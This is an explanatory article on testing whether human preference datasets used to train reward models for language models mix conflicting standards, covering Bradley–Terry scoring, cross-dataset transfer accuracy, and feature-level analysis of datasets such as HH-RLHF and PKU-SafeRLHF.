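# Measuring whether human feedback datasets for language models mix different preferences

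## What preference datasets record and what it means for one to be mixed

A preference dataset is a collection of human choices between responses to the same prompt. Developers use these datasets to train language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, to give answers people like. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to responses people prefer. They then train the language model to write responses that score well, so errors in the scores affect its behaviour.

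A typical training set combines choices made by dozens or thousands of annotators, sometimes from several projects that gave their annotators different instructions. The usual training procedure treats all the choices as if one person had made them by one standard. If the choices follow different rules of preference, the dataset is mixed, and a reward model fitted to it may not describe any one person's preferences. Several statistical tests can check for mixing, but what each can detect depends on what the dataset records, which is often less than the annotators provided.

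### From a choice to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the response that an annotator preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from the dataset PRISM. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was correct, longer and more cautious, but the label does not record which of these qualities mattered or how much. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) points out that a binary choice gives only the order of two responses, not the strength of the preference.

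To get from choices to scores, most projects use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score of response *y* to prompt *x*. The chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The predicted chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their reward scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding ten points to every response changes no prediction, so the scores have no natural zero. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) chose one by shifting their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

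To fit the reward model, developers take a language model, swap its output layer for one that produces a single number, and adjust the parameters to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here *y<sub>w</sub>* is the preferred response, *y<sub>l</sub>* is the rejected one, and the average is over all pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points lower, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Liu and colleagues note that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, fitting the model reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

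Suppose many people label one pair and 70% of them prefer A. The loss is smallest when the reward difference is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which correctly predicts a 70% chance of preferring A. But the fitted model cannot represent *why* the answer was 70%, because *r* takes only a prompt and a response. It has no input for who was judging, what instructions they had, or what they wanted the answer for. Leaving those inputs out amounts to assuming that they make no difference beyond random variation, which is the single-judge assumption. Hidden context is anything that affected a label but is not an input to the reward model.

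Here, two preference sources conflict when they would label the same pair of responses to a prompt differently. Varied prompts alone don't make a pool mixed, because a single scoring rule takes the prompt as an input and can reward caution on a medical question and wit in a limerick.

### What annotators were asked to do

A few datasets recur in this literature. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, trained reward models on one source and tested them on the others. Their five sources were Summarize, WebGPT, OASST1 and the two halves of HH-RLHF. Summarize is the data of Stiennon and colleagues. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had contractors compare answers that came with references from the web. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the worldwide volunteer effort that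 produced OASST1. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected HH-RLHF at the AI company Anthropic, with one task for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

Researchers who study individual disagreement need other data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released the separate annotations behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose makers had published only aggregated labels. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets designed to draw out differences in values.

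| Dataset | What annotators did | Size, judges and labels per pair | What the release holds | Described by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarize | Chose the better summary of a Reddit post | 64,832 comparisons; trained freelancers; usually one label | Individual comparisons | Stiennon and colleagues |
| WebGPT | Rated which answer was more useful, with unsupported claims the first concern | 19,578 comparisons; 56 contractors across the project; one score | Strength of preference, no annotator field | Nakano and colleagues |
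| HH-RLHF, Helpful | Chose the more helpful and honest response | About 118,000 comparisons; mostly US-based crowdworkers; one choice | Choices, no demographic data | Bai and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF, Harmless | Tried to provoke harm and chose the *more* harmful response | About 44,000 comparisons; same recruitment; one choice | Choices, no demographic data | Bai and colleagues |
| OASST1 | Ranked replies by how well they followed written guidelines | 69,614 assistant messages; over 13,500 volunteers; three rankings required | One merged ranking | Kilcher and colleagues |
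| HelpSteer2 | Scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness | 12,000 pairs; three to five annotators | Individual annotations | Zhang and colleagues |
| MultiPref | Chose a response or a tie, and marked the preference slight or significant | 10,000 pairs; four annotators | Individual annotations | Zhang and colleagues |
| PRISM | Judged responses in open, values-guided and controversy-guided conversations | Over 1,500 annotators | Annotators' demographics and value profiles | Imai and colleagues |
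| Community Alignment | Judged responses to value-laden prompts | Annotators across several languages and cultures | Metadata for comparing subgroups | Imai and colleagues |

Unlike all of these, LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is a public website where visitors write their own prompts, see answers from two unnamed models and vote.

The Harmless labels need careful reading because crowdworkers picked the worse of two responses at each turn, then continued the conversation from it. They were "red-teaming", that is, trying to make the model misbehave. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) explains that the reward model must give *lower* scores to more harmful responses, so the "preferred" response in training is the one the worker passed over. That response is only the less harmful of two, in a conversation the worker was steering towards harm. Bai and colleagues came to regret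 this design. They wrote that the data showed models what to avoid but gave little guidance on what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request would look like.

### Four ways a pool can be mixed

Different instructions are the most obvious cause of mixed preferences. Bai and colleagues thought the reply "I can't answer that" was probably enough to get a very good harmlessness score, but it is useless to someone who wanted help. The same person could reject it under one set of instructions and favour it under another, without any change in taste. This may well have happened, because the researchers frequently invited red-teamers to switch to the helpfulness task. Instructions differ less sharply between other datasets. WebGPT's contractors put unsupported information at the top of their list of faults. The OASST1 guidelines put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and told volunteers not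 to rank by length, whereas the Summarize instructions list being short and to the point among the qualities of a good summary.

Preferences can also differ by country, age, religion or education, and the big datasets sampled different groups of people. Of the 21 Summarize labelers who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. Kilcher and colleagues found that the OASST1 volunteers who answered a survey were mostly men, and most of the dataset's messages are in English or Spanish. A difference between two datasets could therefore come from the instructions, the people, or both.

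Preferences also vary with individual taste, which need not follow demographic lines. Zhang and colleagues reproduce a MultiPref prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53. Readers differ in whether they want the full list of considerations or a quick answer that it depends.

What looks like a dataset's overall preference could be the taste of a few prolific annotators, because the work is so unevenly spread. The top five contractors provided around half of WebGPT's data, including demonstrations. When Bai and colleagues reviewed their first Mechanical Turk workers, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data.

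Finally, Zeng and colleagues note that preferences may differ within one person over time as well as between people. The same person might choose the 53-word response about necklaces when in a hurry and the 356-word response when they have an afternoon to spend on the gift. A reward model can take account of the hurry if the prompt mentions it. Otherwise, the hurry is hidden context, and one person in two situations looks the same in the data as two people with different preferences.

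### Noise and preference

Differences in preference are stable, unlike label noise, which is variation from slips and indifference. Given the same pair, instructions and situation, the same person would tend to choose the same way again. With label noise, an annotator misreads a response, or has no preference between the two and picks one anyway, and may answer differently the next time for no reason.

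Agreement rates alone cannot show whether annotators have different preferences or answer inconsistently. Summarize labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time and WebGPT labelers 73%, where random choice between two options would give 50%. On a sample of about 320 HH-RLHF comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. When 70% of annotators choose A over B, it could be that 70% of people always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, or that everybody leans towards A and picks it seven times in ten. Two randomly chosen annotators agree 58% of the time in either case (0.7² + 0.3²). The cases can only be distinguished by asking the same people twice. People with stable preferences would repeat their answer every time, while people who each pick A seven times in ten would repeat theirs 58% of the time.

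There is evidence for both. Summarize reports that its researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of one set of comparisons, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. That suggests much of their disagreement came from details one of them had overlooked, though colleagues also tend to give way to each other in discussion. Zhang and colleagues read pairs with opposed labels and attributed most of the disagreement to taste and ambiguous prompts. Both findings can hold because the tasks differ. Comparing summaries of Reddit posts, after training to match the researchers' judgment, leaves less room for taste than comparing answers to whatever a chatbot user asks.

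Noise can also look like a preference when it is concentrated in one source. In an early attempt to collect better harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues asked red-teamers to pick the least harmful response while still trying to provoke harmful ones. Some found this confusing and made mistakes. Such mistakes all skew the labels in the same direction, so someone comparing datasets would mistake them for a different standard.

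Projects also discard evidence before anyone can test it. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. The original HelpSteer2 release left out samples with high disagreement. Nakano and colleagues kept ties as 50/50 labels but merged "much better" and "better" into one category for training.

OASST1 goes furthest, by merging several people's rankings into one. The method, ranked pairs, counts how many annotators put each response above each other one. It then builds a ranking from these pairwise results, starting with the most lopsided and skipping any that would create a cycle. If two people rank A above B above C and a third ranks B above A above C, the merged order is A, B, C. This order omits the third person's preference for B over A, so a 2–1 result looks the same as a unanimous one. Kilcher and colleagues merged the rankings to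 get a consensus suitable for training, but merging removes much of the evidence needed to detect mixed preferences.

### The hypothesis under test

All the tests share the null hypothesis that the labels come from one scoring rule plus noise. Under this hypothesis, there is a single function *r* such that every label is an independent random draw in which A wins with probability σ(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)), regardless of who gave the label or what instructions they had. Each test looks for a pattern in the labels that this hypothesis does not allow.

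Rejecting the null hypothesis does not prove that people want different things. Imai and colleagues separate the direction of a preference from its strength. They write the probability of preferring one response to another as σ(βΔ*r*), where Δ*r* is the reward difference and β measures how sharply a person distinguishes between responses. Suppose all annotators share the scores 2, 1 and 0 for responses A, B and C, but half have β = 0.5 and half have β = 2. Across the group, A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time each. A single Bradley–Terry model that fits those two figures predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, but the true figure is 86%. The null hypothesis is therefore false for this group, even though everyone in it ranks the responses in the same order.

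How far a test can get beyond a bare rejection depends on the data:

- With single labels from several named sources, such as Summarize and WebGPT, researchers can train on one source and test on another, compare which features of a response win in each, and set one pooled reward model against separate ones. They can show that the sources differ. Whether the instructions, the people or the prompts are responsible usually stays open.
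- With several labels on each pair, as in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, they can measure agreement directly and find the pairs on which annotators chose opposite responses. They can also check whether a reward model that predicts a spread of scores gets the spread right. Without annotator identities they cannot see whether the same people dissent each time.
- With many labels from each of many identified annotators, they can estimate how much people differ on a given feature, such as length, and whether the difference persists from one pair to the next. Demographic records like PRISM's let them ask how much of it follows group lines.
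- With single labels and no record of the source, they can only check whether the labels are consistent with one another, and some mixtures would pass for noise even in unlimited data. OASST1's merged rankings are no use for the most obvious check, a search for cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because the merging has already removed them.

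## Testing a reward model trained on one dataset against the others

If two datasets follow the same scoring rule, a reward model trained on one should rank most of the other's pairs as the annotators did. Testing this requires only the pairs, the labels and the name of the dataset, which almost every release includes. Researchers train one reward model per dataset and run each model on every dataset's test pairs. Transfer accuracy is the share of another dataset's pairs in which the model gives the annotators' choice the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%, and a model whose scores disagree with the labels more often than they agree gets less.

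### Five reward models, five test sets

In the December 2023 version of their paper, Zeng and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of Summarize, WebGPT, OASST1, Helpful and Harmless. They started each from Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with 1.4 billion parameters, which was small even then. They gave every model 17,106 training pairs, the size of WebGPT's training set, so that no source had an advantage. However, an appendix gives identical Helpful and Harmless figures for training sets of about 43,000 pairs, so those two models may have had more. Testing each model on all five datasets gave 25 accuracies, 20 of which measure transfer to a different dataset. The results between Helpful and Harmless, the two halves of HH-RLHF, stand out, and the WebGPT model's result on Summarize is a useful contrast.

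| Trained on | Tested on | Test pairs | Transfer accuracy | Standard errors from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful | Harmless | 2,312 | 35.89% | 13.6 below |
| Harmless | Helpful | 2,352 | 35.67% | 13.9 below |
| WebGPT | Summarize | 3,620 | 49.11% | 1.1 below |

The last column comes from asking how far a model that guessed would stray from 50% by luck. With *n* independent pairs, the standard error is

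$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

which is 1.04 percentage points for 2,312 pairs. The Helpful model is 14.11 points below 50%, or 13.6 standard errors. With 20 transfer results to look through, a careful reader would want about three standard errors before taking any one of them seriously, and both HH-RLHF results clear that easily. The WebGPT model's result on Summarize is what guessing would produce.

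The standard error assumes that the test pairs are independent, but several HH-RLHF pairs can come from one conversation. Even if every four pairs carried only as much information as one, the standard error would double, and the gap would still be nearly seven times that doubled error. The standard error also omits variation between training runs, because each accuracy comes from a single run.

Chance accuracy of 50% is also too weak a baseline. In the published version of the paper, Zeng and colleagues tested base models before any preference training. Pythia-2.8B agreed with the labels on 54.59% of Helpful pairs, 4.5 standard errors above chance, and on 46.84% of Harmless pairs, 3 standard errors below. Even an arbitrary score will correlate with something, perhaps length, which can in turn correlate with the labels. A deviation of three or four standard errors may therefore have nothing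 to do with what a model learned from its source dataset. The HH-RLHF reversals are harder to explain this way, because they are three times as large as the biggest deviation of any base model in the paper.

Accuracy well below 50% is much more informative than accuracy near it. Reversing the Helpful model's scores would rank 64% of Harmless pairs correctly, not far short of the 69% that a Pythia-1.4B model trained on Harmless achieved in the published version. Whatever the Helpful model learned is therefore relevant to the Harmless labels, but in the opposite direction. The WebGPT model was trained on answers to questions and may have learned nothing that applies to summaries, so it could score 49% even if people with identical preferences had labelled the two datasets.

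### Agreed samples, disagreed samples and the size of the scores

Zeng and colleagues also looked at how far apart the scores were. For each reward model, they split the test pairs into agreed samples, where the model scored the annotators' choice higher, and disagreed samples, where it scored the other response higher. (The published version calls these correct and wrong.) "Disagreed" here means that the model and the label differ, not that annotators disagreed with each other. Most of these pairs have only one label, so nobody knows whether a second person would have disagreed with the first.

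The reward difference is positive for agreed samples and negative for disagreed ones, and its distribution shows more than the accuracy does. On the Harmless test pairs, training on Harmless shifted the distribution in one direction relative to the untrained model's, while training on any of the other four sources shifted it in the opposite direction. So in this experiment, Harmless differs from all four other sources, not just from Helpful.

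The spread of the reward differences also varied from model to model, which Zeng and colleagues took as a further sign that the datasets contain different preferences. This is weak evidence because the spread can change without changing any ranking, as it would if all of a model's scores were tripled. The scale of the scores depends on how consistent the labels are. A pair on which 90% of people agree should have a reward difference of 2.2, compared with 0.85 at 70% agreement, so careful and careless annotators with the same tastes would produce different scales. Longer training can also increase the scale.

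The choice of base model also matters. Zeng and colleagues counted the extreme reward differences that models trained on Helpful gave to Helpful test pairs. Pythia-1.4B gave 224 extreme positive differences, averaging 0.87, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave 223, averaging 1.15, even though the annotators were the same.

Reward models can also be compared by how they rank the same responses, which requires no human labels and isn't affected by rescaling the scores. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) compares reward models this way on 300 prompts with ten responses each, which gives 45 pairs of responses per prompt. It reports the share of pairs that two models ranked in opposite orders, and the share of prompts on which both models gave the same response the top score. But reward models can also rank responses differently because their base models or training methods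 differ, so isolating the effect of the datasets requires keeping both fixed, as Zeng and colleagues did.

### How one judge could produce the reversal

Suppose a single person labelled all of HH-RLHF. Asked to compare two replies to a request for a bread recipe, this person picks the one with the fuller instructions. Asked about a request for a poison recipe, the same person picks the refusal. We can write this judge's rule as

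$$r(x,y) = s(x)\,h(y)$$

where *h*(*y*) measures how fully the response does what the user asked, and *s*(*x*) is +1 for ordinary requests and −1 for dangerous ones. A reward model that sees only ordinary requests can fit its training data perfectly by learning *h* and ignoring *s*. On dangerous requests it would then rank every pair backwards. Its transfer accuracy would be 0% if the labels were free of noise, even though one rule generated every label in both datasets.

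The two halves of HH-RLHF come close to this case, since red-teamers steered the Harmless conversations towards harm. A transfer accuracy of 36% therefore shows that the rule a model learns from one half fails on the other, but it does not rule out a single scoring rule for both, which may depend on the prompt. A model trained on both halves could then do well on both, and one Llama 2 7B model trained this way ranked about 72% of each test set correctly.

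Length could account for part of the reversal. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* that the preferred response is the longer one in 59% of Helpful pairs and 43% of Harmless pairs. Always picking the longer response would therefore score above chance on Helpful and below chance on Harmless, where 43% is about half of the way from 50% down to 36%. This doesn't show that the annotators cared about length, since they may have preferred refusals, which tend to be short.

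Datasets can also differ in the kinds of responses annotators compare. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge the safety of responses in HH-RLHF and in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. The preferred response was unsafe in 82.2% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 6.6% of the HH-RLHF pairs. The rejected response was safe in 2.1% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 87.2% of the HH-RLHF pairs. Most PKU-SafeRLHF labels therefore record which of two unsafe responses is less bad, while most HH-RLHF labels record a choice between two safe ones. A reward model could learn to make one kind of comparison well and the other badly even if the annotators of both datasets had the same preferences.

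### Larger models and narrower comparisons

Zeng and colleagues changed their main claim between versions. They write in the abstract of the final version (*Findings of EMNLP*, November 2024) that the effect of mixed preferences depends on model size and data size. They write that larger models with enough capacity can mitigate the harm, while smaller ones struggle. This claim is about models trained on the pooled data. The final version still includes the test of single-source models on one another's data as motivation, and the test still uses Pythia-1.4B.

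The final version contains one indirect check on larger single-source models. Zeng and colleagues ranked the pairs in each test set by the average score of the five models. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average ranked 49% of Harmless pairs and 46% of Summarize pairs correctly, compared with 75% and 71% for the models trained on those sources. They interpret the low figures as a sign of conflict between the five models. Conflict probably explains part of the result, but they averaged raw scores, so the model with the widest scale influenced the average most. A model that had not learned to judge summaries could therefore outweigh the one that had, even if their preferences did not conflict.

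In May 2026, Le and colleagues reported a cleaner repetition with models of 8 billion parameters. They mainly study training a strong model on labels from a weak one, but for comparison they also trained reward models directly on each dataset's original labels. They compared helpfulness datasets only with each other, and did the same for harmlessness datasets. Each cell below gives the accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, then Qwen3-8B.

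| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 / 79.2 | 61.0 / 58.4 | 73.5 / 71.9 |
| Helpful | 67.8 / 65.4 | 72.6 / 71.3 | 71.5 / 75.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 / 69.7 | 64.7 / 63.0 | 77.3 / 77.4 |

| Trained on | Tested on Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | 72.5 / 72.7 | 92.6 / 93.2 | 90.2 / 87.5 |
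| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 / 64.5 | 89.3 / 88.1 | 81.2 / 81.5 |
| RAIL | 70.2 / 69.6 | 96.5 / 95.3 | 91.1 / 92.0 |

All 24 transfer results are at least 58%. When the broad task is the same, the reversal disappears, and a transferred reward model scores on average 5.2 points lower than one trained on the target dataset. These results are means of three runs, with standard deviations below one point, which suggests that Zeng and colleagues' single runs are unlikely to have produced a 14-point reversal by chance.

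The results also help to rule out a labeling error as the cause of the reversal that Zeng and colleagues found. Training on Harmless requires flipping the red-teamers' original choices, and forgetting to do so would produce the same reversal. But models trained on Harmless ranked about 93% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs correctly, which could not happen if the labels in the public release were backwards.

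The remaining losses are hard to interpret because, as Le and colleagues note, their datasets differ in prompts, response styles, annotation procedures and preference policies, and their experiments do not separate the effects of these differences. Prompts average 565 tokens (word fragments) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Helpful, while preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Helpful. The judges also differ, since GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and people labelled HelpSteer3.

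Test sets also differ in difficulty. The RAIL model, trained on fewer than 4,000 pairs, ranked PKU-SafeRLHF pairs better than the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF did, by about seven points. This probably doesn't mean that RAIL captures the preferences of PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators better than their own labels do. Perhaps the test pairs are easy for any model that can recognise harm, while the training labels contain errors or quirks. The useful comparison is therefore between models on the same test set. The Harmless model scored 93% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 73% on its own test set, but this difference is weak evidence of which standard it fits better.

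Humour gives a more extreme case. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) trained models on three collections of joke preferences. A model trained on the Reddit collection ranked 52% of the ScaleAI pairs correctly, whereas a model trained on ScaleAI ranked 72% of the Reddit pairs correctly. Transfer accuracy therefore doesn't measure the distance between two groups' tastes, which would be about the same in both directions.

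Those figures are for models that compare two jokes side by side. With models that score each joke separately, accuracy when training on ScaleAI and testing on Reddit fell from 72% to 46%. The labels and the people behind them were the same, so the drop came from the type of model rather than a conflict in taste. One of the separate-scoring models got only 45% on test pairs from its own source. It hadn't learned that source's preferences, so its accuracy on other sources can't show whether their preferences differ. A table of transfer accuracies therefore needs to include each model's accuracy on its own source.

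### The same pairs under two instructions

To separate the effect of the instructions from that of the prompts, researchers need to apply both sets of instructions to the same pairs. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) started from 44,600 prompts, generated responses with three Llama-family models, and had a team of more than 28 annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Both sets of labels cover the same pairs, so the prompts, topics and lengths are identical and only the question put to the annotators differs.

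The simplest statistic is the conflict rate, the share of pairs in which the more helpful response is also the more harmful one. But noise would produce some conflict even if the two instructions meant the same thing to everyone. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), from a sibling project, crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons. If both questions had measured one underlying preference, a helpfulness label and a safety label from different people would have matched at about the same rate, so around a third of pairs would still have conflicted.

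There is a standard way to correct for this. Write *C* for the conflict rate, and *A<sub>h</sub>* and *A<sub>s</sub>* for the agreement rates on helpfulness and safety. If the annotators judge independently, the correlation between the two underlying preferences is

$$\rho = \frac{1-2C}{\sqrt{(2A_h-1)(2A_s-1)}}$$

With the *Safe RLHF* agreement rates, the denominator is 0.354. A conflict rate of 32% gives a correlation of 1, which means the instructions made no difference. A rate of 45% would give 0.28, and anything above 50% would give a negative correlation, equivalent to a transfer accuracy below chance. PKU-SafeRLHF's own agreement rates are the right ones for its labels. Ji and colleagues report that having people and AI annotate together made the dataset more consistent, and more consistent labels would mean less conflict from noise alone.

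A controlled version of Zeng and colleagues' experiment could use the same data to train a reward model on the helpfulness labels and test it on held-out pairs with the harmlessness labels. If the model scored 36%, the cause could not be differences in prompts or response lengths, so the two instructions would have to reward different things in the same responses.

Even so, the result would apply only to the prompts in the dataset. Models wrote 77.6% of PKU-SafeRLHF's prompts, and Ji and colleagues instructed them to write requests that violate safety guidelines. Helpfulness and harmlessness ought to conflict most often on such requests, and may hardly conflict at all when someone asks for a bread recipe. A high conflict rate would also show that the annotation instructions affect the labels, but it wouldn't show that people's preferences differ.

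One result in *Safe RLHF* suggests differences between people. Crowdworkers' agreement fell to 61.65% when they had to give a single overall judgment instead of judging helpfulness and safety separately. They may have weighed helpfulness against safety differently from one another, or they may have answered less consistently because the combined question is vaguer. Asking the same workers twice would help to distinguish between these explanations.

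A similar test changes the rubric while keeping the response the same. *CourtGuard* (2026) compared PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels with a stricter rubric. The labels that flipped were mostly for borderline responses that gave harm-related facts in a neutral tone. PKU-SafeRLHF's rules could pass such a response as safe, while the stricter rubric counted it as helping someone do harm. The researchers concluded that the flips were systematic rather than random.

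The missing experiment would take little work for HH-RLHF. Annotators with the helpfulness instructions could relabel a few hundred Harmless pairs, and annotators with the harmlessness instructions could relabel some Helpful ones. With 500 pairs, the standard error is 2.2 points, which is small enough to detect a reversal of around 14 points. If the same people did both tasks, differences between annotators could not explain a difference in the labels. Selecting test pairs of matching length or topic would take even less work, but it controls only for the features that are matched.

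### Scoring every dataset with one outside model

Another variant applies one existing reward model to all the datasets instead of training a new one. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored five open preference datasets with FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They checked how often the response marked as preferred got the higher score. The rate was only 70–80% for TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. It was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, where a bug or a missing feature can determine which response is better.

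Djuhera and colleagues treat many of the mismatches as faulty labels, and they found that filtering by reward score, prompt quality and task type together gave better training data. The method is much weaker as a test for mixed human preferences, because only some of the labels come from people. HelpSteer's labels come from averaged human ratings, but UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4, and TuluDPO overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback. A mismatch in UltraFeedback is therefore a disagreement between two AI systems, which may be weak evidence about human preferences.

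Agreement of 70–80% with human labels is also not obviously low. Annotators on Summarize and WebGPT agreed with each other 72–73% of the time, so a reward model that matches human labels at that rate does about as well as another person would. FsfairX's developers also trained it on a broad mixture of preference datasets. If that mixture included any of the five datasets, the model was tested partly on data it had already seen, which would raise the figures.

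The choice of outside model also makes a large difference. *DualEval* (2026) ran two reward models on the same 891 human-labelled pairs from a chatbot arena. Depending on the subject, a public model matched the human choice 57–71% of the time and a proprietary one 72–88%. The gap on coding questions was 17 percentage points. Djuhera and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with a second reward model and reached similar conclusions, so it is less likely that FsfairX alone explains their results.

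Similar scores from an outside model do not show that two datasets share a standard, either. Suppose two groups label the same pairs, and each agrees with the outside model on 75% of them. The groups could agree with each other on every pair, if they disagree with the model on the same quarter, or on only half the pairs, if they disagree with it on quarters that don't overlap.

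## Finding which response features the datasets reward differently

When a reward model ranks another dataset's pairs backwards, researchers can't tell from its accuracy which qualities of the responses caused the reversal. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to look for them. The method, first released in October 2025, lists how a dataset's paired responses differ and estimates how much each difference raises or lowers a response's chance of winning. It needs the same data as a transfer test, and researchers don't have to guess in advance which features matter.

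### What a dataset is able to measure

Movva and colleagues call a feature a measurable preference if it varies between the two responses in a pair, and an expressed preference if it also predicts which response the annotator chose. If both responses in every pair are equally polite, we cannot tell from the labels whether annotators care about politeness.

The PRISM and Community Alignment projects both told annotators to start "values-guided" conversations, but generated the responses differently. PRISM sampled from 21 language models at a setting that makes their output more random. Community Alignment prompted a single model to write four answers with diverse values. As a result, PRISM's responses differ mostly in style, tone and whether they answer the question, while Community Alignment's differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

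One group mainly had the chance to show a preference about refusals, and the other a preference about luxury, so comparing only their expressed preferences might make it seem that they care about different things. If two datasets show no conflict on a feature, that may be because one of them hardly measures it.

### From two responses to a change in win rate

Movva and colleagues first convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They then subtract response B's embedding from response A's to represent how the responses differ. People can't interpret the individual numbers in the result.

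To get readable features, they train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small neural network learns to rebuild each difference from 32 numbers, but only about four per pair can be nonzero. This limit pushes the network towards differences that recur across many pairs. Each number is positive if A has more of the feature, negative if B does, and zero if the feature is absent.

To describe each feature in words, GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of the feature and proposes a short description, such as "uses emojis". GPT-5 mini then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response in each fits the description better. The correlation between these marks and the feature's values is called the description's fidelity. Movva and colleagues drop features whose correlation is not statistically significant, which leaves an average of 19.6 out of 32 per dataset. The mean fidelity is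 0.33, so the descriptions only roughly describe what the features detect, and the researchers recommend reading the underlying pairs before drawing conclusions.

None of this uses the labels, so it can be done before paying anyone to annotate. The labels come in at the last step, a logistic regression for each feature. Let *D* be 1 if response A has more of the feature and 0 if response B does, leaving out pairs where it is absent. Let *ℓ* be the difference in word count. The model is

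$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta D + \gamma \ell)$$

The word count is there so that a feature such as "gives detailed explanations" doesn't get the credit for a general preference for long answers. The change in win rate is then

$$\Delta_{\text{win}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\alpha + \beta + \gamma \ell) - \sigma(\alpha + \gamma \ell)\big]$$

This is how much A's predicted chance of winning rises, on average, when A has the feature instead of B. On LMArena, refusing a request changes the win rate by −31 percentage points, which means that a refusal wins about a third of the time, after allowing for length. Movva and colleagues put the responses in random order, so A's win rate when A has the feature and its win rate when B has it add up to 100%, and a gap of 31 points means 34.5% against 65.5%. Subtracting 31 points from 50% would give 19%, which is too low.

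### How much of the labels the features explain

Movva and colleagues tested how much the features capture together by predicting the labels from all of them at once. They used AUC to compare these predictions with those of a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B. AUC is the chance that a model gives response A a higher probability of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that B won, so guessing scores 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model averaged 0.766.

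| Dataset | AUC, sparse features | AUC, full embeddings | AUC, reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, which is high given that each pair has about four active features. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* describes a similar analysis of six datasets, in which five to ten concepts accounted for much of what the embeddings could predict.

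HH-RLHF is the exception, and its two halves also produced the reversal in the transfer test. One likely reason is that the features describe only the responses. If annotators want a full answer to a question about bread and a refusal to one about poison, a single coefficient for "answers the request" averages two opposite effects. Consistent with this, complying with the request or engaging with the topic changes the win rate in HH-RLHF by only −4 points, and apologising or refusing instead of giving substance changes it by −3. Movva and colleagues treat HH-RLHF as one dataset, so they would miss a conflict between its halves.

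Letting the effect of a response's embedding depend on the prompt raised the AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, but the average gain across datasets was below 0.01. Most of the gap between the embeddings and the reward model on HH-RLHF remains unexplained.

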